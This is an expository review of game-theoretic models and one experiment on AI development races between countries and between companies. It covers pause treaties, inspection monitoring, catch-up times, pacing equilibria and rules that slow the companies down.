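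Smaller countries can do little about this. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* considers allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins, which Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower has to finish first, keep control of its AI and avoid a devastating war. Even then, the smaller country would have no recourse if the superpower later turned on it.

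The model rules out coordination by assumption, so the absence of a verified pause among its three outcomes isn't evidence that a pause is impossible. It forecasts where a race leads if nobody creates a way to stop it. The outcomes also differ in how final they are. Amadori and colleagues state that if AI this powerful escaped human control, the loss would be irreversible. A war could also be final, but it might instead destroy enough chips and factories to end the race, or leave survivors who restart it.

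The claim that dominance would be permanent rests on the view that once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a survey of expert opinion by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes this view. Whether the gap grows depends on how it is measured. If both sides improve at the same steady exponential rate, the absolute gap grows, but the follower stays the same number of months behind and the ratio between them doesn't change. The leader pulls away in relative terms only if better AI also raises the rate of growth. Even then, it has to use the lead before a rival steals the model or attacks. According to this doctrine, the leader would do so by forcibly stopping every other AI program.

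Amadori and colleagues also describe a group of experts who expect AI to replace much human work without letting one country dominate the rest or causing extinction. If that group is right, coming second in the race is bearable, so *W* is low in the four-worlds game and a pause is easier to sustain.

### An equilibrium is not a trap

Racing is a stable outcome, or equilibrium, if neither country gains by stopping alone. Even when racing is the only equilibrium, the two countries may be able to stop safely together, and the race is inescapable only if they cannot.

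The four-worlds game with *C* at 1 shows the difference between the two. Racing is the only equilibrium, but a joint pause is available and both countries prefer it, by 0.50 to 0.28. The pause is unstable because each country would gain by racing while the other pauses, though only by 0.07. A reliable penalty of 0.08 for racing would make the pause stable, even if neither country changed its view of the danger.

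Since the countries choose only once, the game can't show directly whether a race becomes harder to leave over time, but its thresholds suggest one way this could happen. Suppose that *C* stays at 1 while researchers gradually learn what it takes to build superintelligence, so that σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The cooperation threshold then rises from 0.76 to 1.59. This closes the decision window for a self-enforcing pause, which two equal countries could have kept without penalties, even though neither values victory or catastrophe any differently. They can still keep a pause with penalties if the penalty is large enough and they set it up in time.

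A state that nobody can leave is not necessarily an equilibrium in any useful sense. After a misaligned superintelligence has escaped, both governments might badly want to stop it, but a treaty between them would change nothing. In Tan's game, the race becomes irreversible only when one country deploys. Both countries can still wait until then, so liability or prize-sharing has to be in place before deployment.

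## How the time to answer a secret advance shrinks during a pause

A penalty for racing can hold a pause together only if each country finds out about a breach while it can still respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time a country has to respond and how that changes during the pause. The time shrinks even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding computing power ("compute") that a secret program could use. In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep the pause only until month 18.9.

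### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

Gan measures AI capability with an index, *F*, which rises from 0 to 1 over a country's takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress depends on how much compute goes into research and on how much the current AI helps:

speed of progress = φ(*F*) × √(research compute)

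The first factor, φ, grows tenfold between 0 and 1. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a country needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. Gan assumes total compute doubles every six months. At a fixed level of capability, a country could therefore do research twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two.

At full speed, a country puts 50 percent of its compute into making AI more capable, 5 percent into safety research, and the remaining 45 percent into serving customers. Gan uses the same split in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). With this split, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. The first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half only three.

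The danger has two sources. "State hazard" comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it adds up month by month. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. The chance per month of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control is

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later level to 36 percent of what it would have been. A pause removes the step hazard and lets a country learn before it reaches the more dangerous levels, but the models already in use still carry their state hazard.

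One country's full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months. The second country is six months behind, and its safety research is half as productive.

The 18 months and the 75 percent are example numbers from the AI Futures Project's illustration of a risk limit, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates either. Gan sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause would lower the 75 percent to 40, another figure from that illustration. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) introduced this takeoff model and found that a regulator can't guarantee both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline for development without knowing a minimum for the productivity of safety research. A further companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026),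 adds competing companies. Because the model's inputs are so uncertain, the exact dates matter less than what makes them earlier or later.

### Why a paused leader stays ahead for a year

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

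Gan turns this into a formula. The follower's own research adds *a* to its capability each month, and diffusion from the leader closes a share δ of the remaining gap. Suppose the leader halts when the gap is *G*₀, and *a* stays constant. The gap then shrinks at the rate *a* + δ*G*, so after *t* months it is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ)e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

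*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*.

Here *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. The raw lead is the time the follower would need if it kept up the speed it had at that moment, or *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀). Dividing one by the other,

*T*/raw lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*,

which is greater than 1 whenever diffusion contributes anything. A raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 require *u* to be about 3.9, so that 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader. Six months after the halt, a follower that had kept its original speed would have drawn level. In the formula, 31 percent of the gap is still there, and the follower is moving at less than half its original speed because there is less left to copy.

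The full model also lets the follower's research speed up as its compute and AI improve. It matches the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time only if diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share, and it depends heavily on the lead. In the simple formula, a raw lead of four months would imply a share of 94 percent, and a lead of eight months would imply 58 percent.

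### What the leader can do without an agreement

If the leader pauses alone, the follower overtakes it after 12 months. Gan simulates how such a pause affects the risk of a global catastrophe, assuming that the paused country moves its research compute into safety.

| | If the first country to finish ends the danger from both | If both takeoffs run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
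| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the first column, a 12-month pause by both countries gives a risk of 27 percent, hardly better than the leader's pause alone. An agreement is valuable mainly because it can last longer. A joint pause of 36 months lowers the risk to 2.3 percent.

The second column is a reason to be cautious about all of these numbers. Gan's baseline assumes that the winner removes the danger from the other country's AI, for example through a defensive intervention. Without that assumption, the follower carries on with weaker safety research after the leader has finished, and most of the benefit of a pause disappears.

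The leader could also slow down without halting. In the simple version of the model, it never loses its lead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the full model, that takes only about 0.86 percent of its compute. But at that speed, the gap narrows until the leader has almost no time to respond to anything.

When the leader slows down also matters. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and better AI can help with safety. Gan finds that a rule for doing this can look best for the leader alone but be among the worst if the follower keeps racing. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent when Gan ignores the follower, but it raises the global chance from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader spends extra months near the top of the index and the follower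 arrives there too and adds its own risk. Holding research at 5 percent of compute and safety at 25 percent throughout spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the global chance to 41 percent.

### Why the response window closes while the gap stays fixed

If both countries stop making their AI more capable and continue only with safety research, the gap between them stays the same. If the follower then starts a secret program (a breakout), the leader can keep its lead by restarting before the follower catches up. The leader's response window is therefore the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart.

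The catch-up time is shorter when the breakout comes later in the pause. A program that starts after one year of pause has four times the compute, so the follower's own research runs twice as fast as at the start. After two years it runs four times as fast. Diffusion doesn't speed up, because it depends only on the gap. In the simple formula, *u* falls from 3.9 to about 2 after one year and about 1 after two, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.2 and then 5.1. The full model gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two.

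Inspectors could miss that the time to answer is shrinking if they watched only what each country's AI can do. An inspection system that discovers every breach within ten months is fast enough at the start of the pause. If it took the full ten months to discover a breach that began at month 12, the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month earlier.

Davidson's criticism of Plan A, written for Forethought, relies on the same mechanism. Gan assumes that ten times the compute makes research only 3.2 times as fast, compared with five times in the Plan A estimate. Even so, by Gan's formula, a full takeoff would last about 3.6 months after a 36-month pause, and about ten days after the 10,000-fold growth in compute that Davidson calculates for Plan A by 2040. If the supply of chips were frozen, as Davidson suggests, the catch-up time would be the same at every date.

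### What makes cheating unprofitable

Gan adds a game between the two countries to find out when the window becomes too short. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

In Gan's model, surviving is worth 1 to each country, and controlling the outcome is worth another 4, which they split equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that advances while the other keeps pausing gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control, so the payoffs are an illustration. Without monitoring,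 the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries advance.

Monitoring gives a country a chance of catching its rival in time. If inspectors produce findings at an average rate of *m* per month once a breach is under way, they discover it within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). The other country then restarts and both get 1.0. If they don't discover it in time, the cheater gets 3.2. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as this gamble when

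2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*),

which means that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. This is the deterrence bound. The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes.

The countries also have to want the agreement. Each accepts only if its payoff after monitoring, 2.5 − 27*m*, is at least the 1.0 it would get from the race. This participation bound limits *m* to 0.0556, or one finding every 18 months on average.

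Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below this length at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
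| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but its burden would make the pause worth less to both countries than the race, which is worth 1.0.

Deterrence in this sense is fairly weak. A 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but at that level a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even at the start of the pause, if the countries spent everything they gained from cooperation on monitoring, they would have only a 49 percent chance of discovering a breach in time. Gan assumes that governments judge a gamble by its average payoff. A government that cared more about the worst case might never sign an agreement that its rival had such a good chance of breaking successfully.

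### What moves the closing date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| A full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 19.1 |
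| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Gan considers a planned pause of 36 months. With monitoring at half the cost, cooperation can be sustained until month 31.8, when the scheduled restart is too close for a cheater to overtake before it. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start, because the critical window becomes 13.79 months, longer than the follower's window of 12 months.

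Each month a government spends restarting leaves it one month less to answer a secret advance. It also makes that window close about four months earlier, because the window shrinks by less than a month for each month of pause.

**Closer rivals.** The 12-month window applies to a follower that mostly copies the leader. A follower that got only 41 percent of its initial progress from diffusion would at first need 7.6 months to catch up, and cooperation would end at month 2.5. One that was six months behind, had as much compute as the leader and didn't need to copy would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would lower the critical window to 3.45 months and make an agreement possible, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months.

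If the two countries are equally capable, a secret program puts the cheater ahead at once, so how long cooperation is supportable depends on how large a lead is decisive. If a six-month lead is decisive, cooperation is never supportable. If the decisive lead is nine months, cooperation is supportable until month 5.7, and if it is 12 months, until month 12.4. This is awkward for Plan A, because publishing algorithms and letting China nearly catch up in compute moves the two countries away from Gan's main example and towards the cases in which agreements end early.

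The closing date also depends on how the countries expect to fare in a race. If the leader expected to get 55 percent of the control instead of half, the follower would have less to lose by racing, and the closing date would move up to month 10.8. The leader can also cheat, and Gan's main example fixes the follower's time to respond at 12 months. If that time also shrinks, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

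**Matched safety research.** An agreement could commit the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In the simulation, this lowers the risk over a 36-month joint pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises the value of a joint pause to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The two risks are largely unrelated, so month 25.5 is only a rough indication of how large the effect could be. The benefit would remain even if the cost of monitoring rose by up to 27 percent.

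Verifying this research might be harder than Gan's model allows for. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, because most projects mix the two. In its modeling, spending 25 percent of compute on safety advances capability as much as spending another 5 percent on capability directly. By Gan's square-root rule, 5 percent of compute produces almost a third of full-speed progress, so countries that did a lot of safety research during a pause would still be advancing their capabilities.

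Gan assumes the follower's secret program runs as fast as its open one would have, which seems too pessimistic if the inspections work at all. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert roughly 0.5 percent of the world's compute. In Plan A, China starts with 8 percent, so the secret project would have a sixteenth of China's pre-deal compute, and its own research would run at a quarter of the speed. The simple formula then gives a catch-up time of about 21 months instead of 12. Compute would have to grow for two years to bring that back down to 12 months.

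Slower compute growth is another reason why the time to answer a secret advance might shrink more slowly in Plan A. During its long pause from 2035 to 2040, compute doubles only every one to three years. Stretching Gan's timeline in proportion would move the date when the window closes from month 18.9 to between three and nine years, and Plan A's five-year pause lies within that range. But the comparison is loose, because Gan's countries pause just after AI has automated machine learning engineering, whereas Plan A's long pause begins at the level where Gan's takeoff period ends.

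### When the threat to resume racing is not credible

The deterrence bound assumes that a country that discovers a breach will restart its own program. It does so in the main example, because restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. But the game's risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent represent what governments believe, and are much lower than the risks in the takeoff model, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time.

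If a race has an 80 percent chance of killing everyone, restarting is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. Waiting is worth at least zero, even if the rival's program alone is as dangerous as a race. The leader would therefore rather let the follower get ahead than race. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring deters it. On these payoffs, the threat to restart can be credible only if the risk from a race is below 70 percent.

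With the takeoff model's own risks, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4 of the pause. Safety research takes 6.1 months to bring the risk down far enough. But it also makes racing less bad compared with cooperating, so the countries will pay less for monitoring. Meanwhile, the response window keeps shrinking.

Nobody can enforce the pause during the first six months, because the safety work that makes the agreement enforceable is still under way. Either the countries would have to do that work before the pause, or the leader would have to accept the risk of pausing without a credible threat.

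Gan also tries a lower risk, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe from a full-speed takeoff and a 28 percent chance from a race. Restarting is then credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little by cooperating that the agreement is supportable only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 at half the monitoring cost. Greater danger here gives both countries more reason to agree to a pause, as in the four-worlds game, but beyond some point it also makes them unwilling to punish a cheater.

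### How far the clock is evidence of lock-in

A pause that began at month 0 can be kept until month 18.9 at the latest. Catch-up time sets no such deadline for leaving a race, because while both countries race at full speed, the follower's catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months, which is longer than the critical window. The countries could therefore begin a monitored pause at any point in the takeoff period if the payoffs stayed the same. Gan holds the payoffs fixed, but they might well change as the prize came closer.

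Passing month 18.9 is reversible too. If monitoring became half as expensive at month 20, the critical window would drop to 3.45 months while the follower would still need more than six to catch up, so the countries could sustain cooperation again. They could also stop adding chips or agree on an earlier restart. In the six-state model, the edge from racing to a verified pause still exists, but the countries no longer consider it worth taking.

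The breakout is irreversible only because Gan assumes it is. A country that breaks out can't change its mind, and its rival can't punish it later. Gan calls a late breakout "absorbing" and explains that these restrictions keep the game small. In the takeoff model itself, however, the follower's lead can be reversed. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the whole 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader then restarts on schedule and still completes its takeoff first, at month 39.6. This happens because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. Gan accepts that a breakout is decisive in this calibration only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it before either side finishes.

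Before the closing date, cooperation is possible but not assured. Enough monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, but racing by both countries remains an equilibrium however good the monitoring is, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. The two governments would therefore still have to convince each other that they meant to comply.

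If the agreement lapsed at month 18.9 and both countries openly resumed racing, the pause would still have greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe in Gan's simulation. That risk is 80 percent without a pause, 27 percent after a joint pause of 12 months, and 7 percent after one of 24, provided that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. But the compute accumulated by then would shorten the leader's takeoff from 18 months to about eight, so the two governments would have less than half as long to negotiate a second pause.

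## Races between companies in two models and one experiment

Companies could also slow down without waiting for their governments. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor slowing down if their competitors did the same, but Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why coordination is so difficult. In their next paper, they ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without an agreement.

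### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only while at least one company's AI is above the threshold. It can then strike at any moment and end both companies' profits for good. A pause doesn't remove this risk at once, because the existing AI stays above the threshold until the threshold catches up.

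Each company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the smaller rate β. The companies can pace, which here means rising together along the threshold at speed *g*, or they can race at full speed. Because the risk may change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. They compare it with two cutoffs:

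lower cutoff = (1 − *g*)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − *g*)α.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each company gets if both race instead of pacing. The upper cutoff is the extra growth a company gets by speeding up alone. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the companies race and pacing can't last. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is stable but always racing isn't, because a company with a small lead would do better to pace for a while, even against a rival that never slows down.

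In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is one half, the discount rate is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so both outcomes are stable. For each unit of current profit, the companies can expect

pacing forever: 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400

racing forever: 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345.

Both companies would rather they both paced, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. If a company with a small lead paces until a racing rival catches up, and then races too, it gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start. This is a stag hunt, like the Trust case in the two-country game, except that the companies can reconsider at every moment.

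The model has no fixed unit of time. If a company racing against a rival that stood still would double its profit in a year, one unit is about 35 months. The cutoffs are then a 16 and a 29 percent chance of disaster per year, so companies that care only about profit would pace only if they were very worried about disaster. Companies that also counted the harm to everyone else would pace at lower risks.

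Faster safety progress and more patient owners both favor pacing. But if risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

### How the companies deter cheating

Fudenberg and Koh describe two ways in which pacing can sustain itself. In one, the companies base their decisions only on their current positions. If one pulls ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader usually does best to let it, by pausing if the leader is above the threshold and pacing if it is on the threshold. Companies don't need the threat of revenge to keep them from speeding up, because a temporary lead isn't worth the higher risk of disaster.

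The other is a grim trigger, in which both companies pace until one of them races, and then both race forever. This threat is credible as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, because up to that point a company's best response to a racing rival is to race. In this range, pacing can last exactly when both companies prefer permanent pacing to a permanent race. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, no threat helps, since a company can always secure the value of a race by racing.

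Above the upper cutoff the threat is no longer believable, but the companies don't need it, because neither would gain by racing even if its rival kept pacing. In Gan's treaty game, by contrast, too much danger makes a pause unenforceable. A cheater in that game can win control of the outcome outright, whereas a company that races in this model only adds to its profit gradually and risks the disaster the whole time.

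### Why a hidden lead makes cheating pay

In the setup so far, each company immediately sees what the other has built. In practice, companies have internal models that the public doesn't know about, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Rivals see only deployed models, and a model earns profits and creates risk only after it is deployed.

A company can now race in secret for the length of the lag, *L*. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheater is ahead by *L*(1 − *g*), so a longer lag gives it a larger lead. The lead is permanent because neither company can go faster than full speed, and the rival's punishment therefore no longer takes away what the cheater gained.

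Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive. The table applies it to the example above, but with a constant hazard, and gives the results in months on the same scale as before.

| Hazard | Chance of disaster per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13% | Pacing never lasts |
| 0.6 | 19% | 3 months |
| 0.75 | 23% | 9 months |
| 0.9 | 27% | 21 months |
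| 1 or more | 29% or more | Any lag |

A lag of a few months would therefore matter only if the danger were close to the lower cutoff. But the example assumes very impatient companies, for which a dollar of profit a year from now is worth 35 cents today. If it were worth 66 cents, the longest lag at a hazard of 0.9 would rise from 21 months to more than five years.

Companies can shorten the lag by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an evaluator such as METR with staff inside the company. This makes pacing possible in more cases but doesn't guarantee it, because whenever there is a lag, a joint race is an equilibrium at every level of risk.

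*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, shows that better information can even backfire. In its model, a company that stops can never restart, and the danger comes from developing AI, not from using it. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before a definite level of capability. If they find out too slowly, it is possible that neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain. A company may also suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, two reasonable companies race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race forever. Faster detection can at first make an immediate stop unstable, because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than go first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

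### How far past the threshold a race can still turn back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, cooperation between two companies depends on how far they are above the safety threshold. Rising capability doesn't by itself make cooperation harder, because profits grow in proportion to capability and companies on the threshold face the same choice at every level. Under the pacing strategy, companies that are tied and not too far above the threshold pause until safety catches up and then pace. Beyond a certain distance they race forever, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued risk.

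So a race that has begun can return to pacing, up to a point. Sometimes a leader above the threshold even does best to race a little further and then pause. The point of no return follows from the payoffs and isn't a separate assumption. It isn't strictly a point of no return, though, because both companies could still stop but prefer not to, and a law could change that.

How soon the companies reach the point beyond which they never pause depends on how the hazard grows. In the example, it rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. By the paper's formulas, two companies that start racing at the threshold would then take about 45 months to reach that point, with a 93 percent chance of a disaster on the way. If the hazard instead jumped to 0.9 at the threshold and stayed there, they would take about four months, with an 11 percent chance of a disaster. With a constant hazard,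 racing on doesn't increase the risk per month, so the companies have less reason to pause.

The assumption that safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do makes a late return harder, because a company that pauses can't shorten the wait by moving its researchers and chips to safety work.

### Three companies and a prize for leading

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, being ahead brings a slightly higher payoff each month. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds a prize for commercial leadership that one company wins. Gan uses the same takeoff model he used for the treaty between countries, but with three companies. Each company chooses once, for the whole takeoff period, what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out all three.

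The prize is half of the industry's value. Arriving a month earlier multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, and arriving a year earlier multiplies them by 2.5. A company a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

A company that takes one month longer loses 0.25 percent of its expected value from waiting and another 2.5 percent because its chance of the prize falls. In return, it reduces only the danger from its own AI, which is a third of the total. Delaying alone is therefore worthwhile only if a month's delay by all three companies would reduce the industry's cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3, percentage points. If the three companies delay together, nobody's chance of the prize changes and the danger falls at all of them, so a reduction of 0.25 points is enough, 1/33 of the reduction needed when one company delays alone.

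| | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The speed all three would choose together | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, but with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and 75 percent in the first row are example inputs, the same ones as in the treaty model, not findings. From them, Gan works out how much an early arrival must be worth for companies to race that fast. Gan then derives the speed they would choose together, which is close to a complete halt of capability research. It is this slow partly because these companies are patient, with a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and because the model leaves out the income they earn from customers along the way. The joint choice also reflects only the companies' interests, so it doesn't count what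 customers lose by waiting or how a catastrophe would harm everyone else.

If full speed carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, cooperating companies would choose a speed that lowered the chance to 3.8 percent. Racing would still be several times as dangerous as cooperating, but the difference in risk would shrink from 69 percentage points to 21.

The companies race faster than they would like because they compete for the prize and because each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. How much each reason explains depends on which one Gan removes first. If the prize stops depending on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent. If each company instead counts all the danger from its own AI but still competes for the prize, the chance falls to 33 percent. Averaged over the two orders, competition for the prize explains about 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent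 at the lower danger level.

### Which rules slow the companies down

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One company alone adopts the jointly preferred speed | 57% |
| All spend 25% of compute on safety but choose their own speed | 54% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 12% |
| One binding limit on research for all three | 6% |
| All publish every capability finding at once | 6% |

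When one company slows down alone, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The slowdown brings only 27 percent of the benefit of a rule for all three companies. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Extra safety work also has a limited effect. If all three companies have to spend a quarter of their compute on safety, they raise capability research to the remaining 75 percent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards, but it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In the model, such audits can reduce the danger, but they don't reduce what each company gains from going faster.

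Immediate publication works as well as a binding limit because no company can get ahead of the others, and each company's research makes everyone's AI more dangerous, including its own. This is the strongest argument in the model for the openness that Plan A calls for, but if companies publish late or keep some research private, part of the reward for speed comes back. Gan also leaves out foreign companies, which would be able to read the findings.

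More competitors make catastrophe more likely. Two companies would put 11 percent of their compute into capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four or five would put all the compute not used for safety research into capability research, and the chance would be 81 percent. These figures apply if the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies.

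Each company in the model sets its speed once and keeps to it, so the model can't show whether cooperation becomes harder as capability rises, or whether a race can return to pacing. The closest evidence is a comparison of separate races, not stages of one race, in which companies compete harder when takeoff is faster. With the reward for arriving early unchanged, they put 33 percent of their compute into capability research if a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months and 95 percent if it lasts a year or less.

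### An experiment with 338 players

The two models assume that companies calculate their best strategy correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed what people do in such a race. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, mostly in 2024. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

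Each player ran a company and, in every round, chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the rival's choice. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But the winner, unlike the loser, might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

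The last three columns of the table give the average points per player that the rules imply for a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe lose almost everything. But a single Unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it adds little risk. Players in all three groups therefore had good reason to choose Unsafe at least occasionally. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe. In the paper's own comparison of four simple strategies, always choosing Unsafe is an equilibrium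 at 10 and 60 percent. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to open with Safe and then copy the rival's last move.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected players to be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

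The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first players behaved. Its members chose Unsafe more often than the 60 percent group, by 0.34 standard deviations, and more often than the 90 percent group, by 0.32. Both differences are barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Nationality didn't predict Unsafe choices in the analysis, but the comparison is still weaker than one between groups that played at the same time.

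### What the players responded to

The experiment's best-known findings are exploratory. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn against reading the findings as cause and effect.

**The rival's last move** was the strongest predictor in the main analysis. After a rival had chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high, depending on what else the analysis included. But in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others from the start, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

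**Being behind.** The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Across all situations, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, because leaders who had just chosen Unsafe tended to choose it again.

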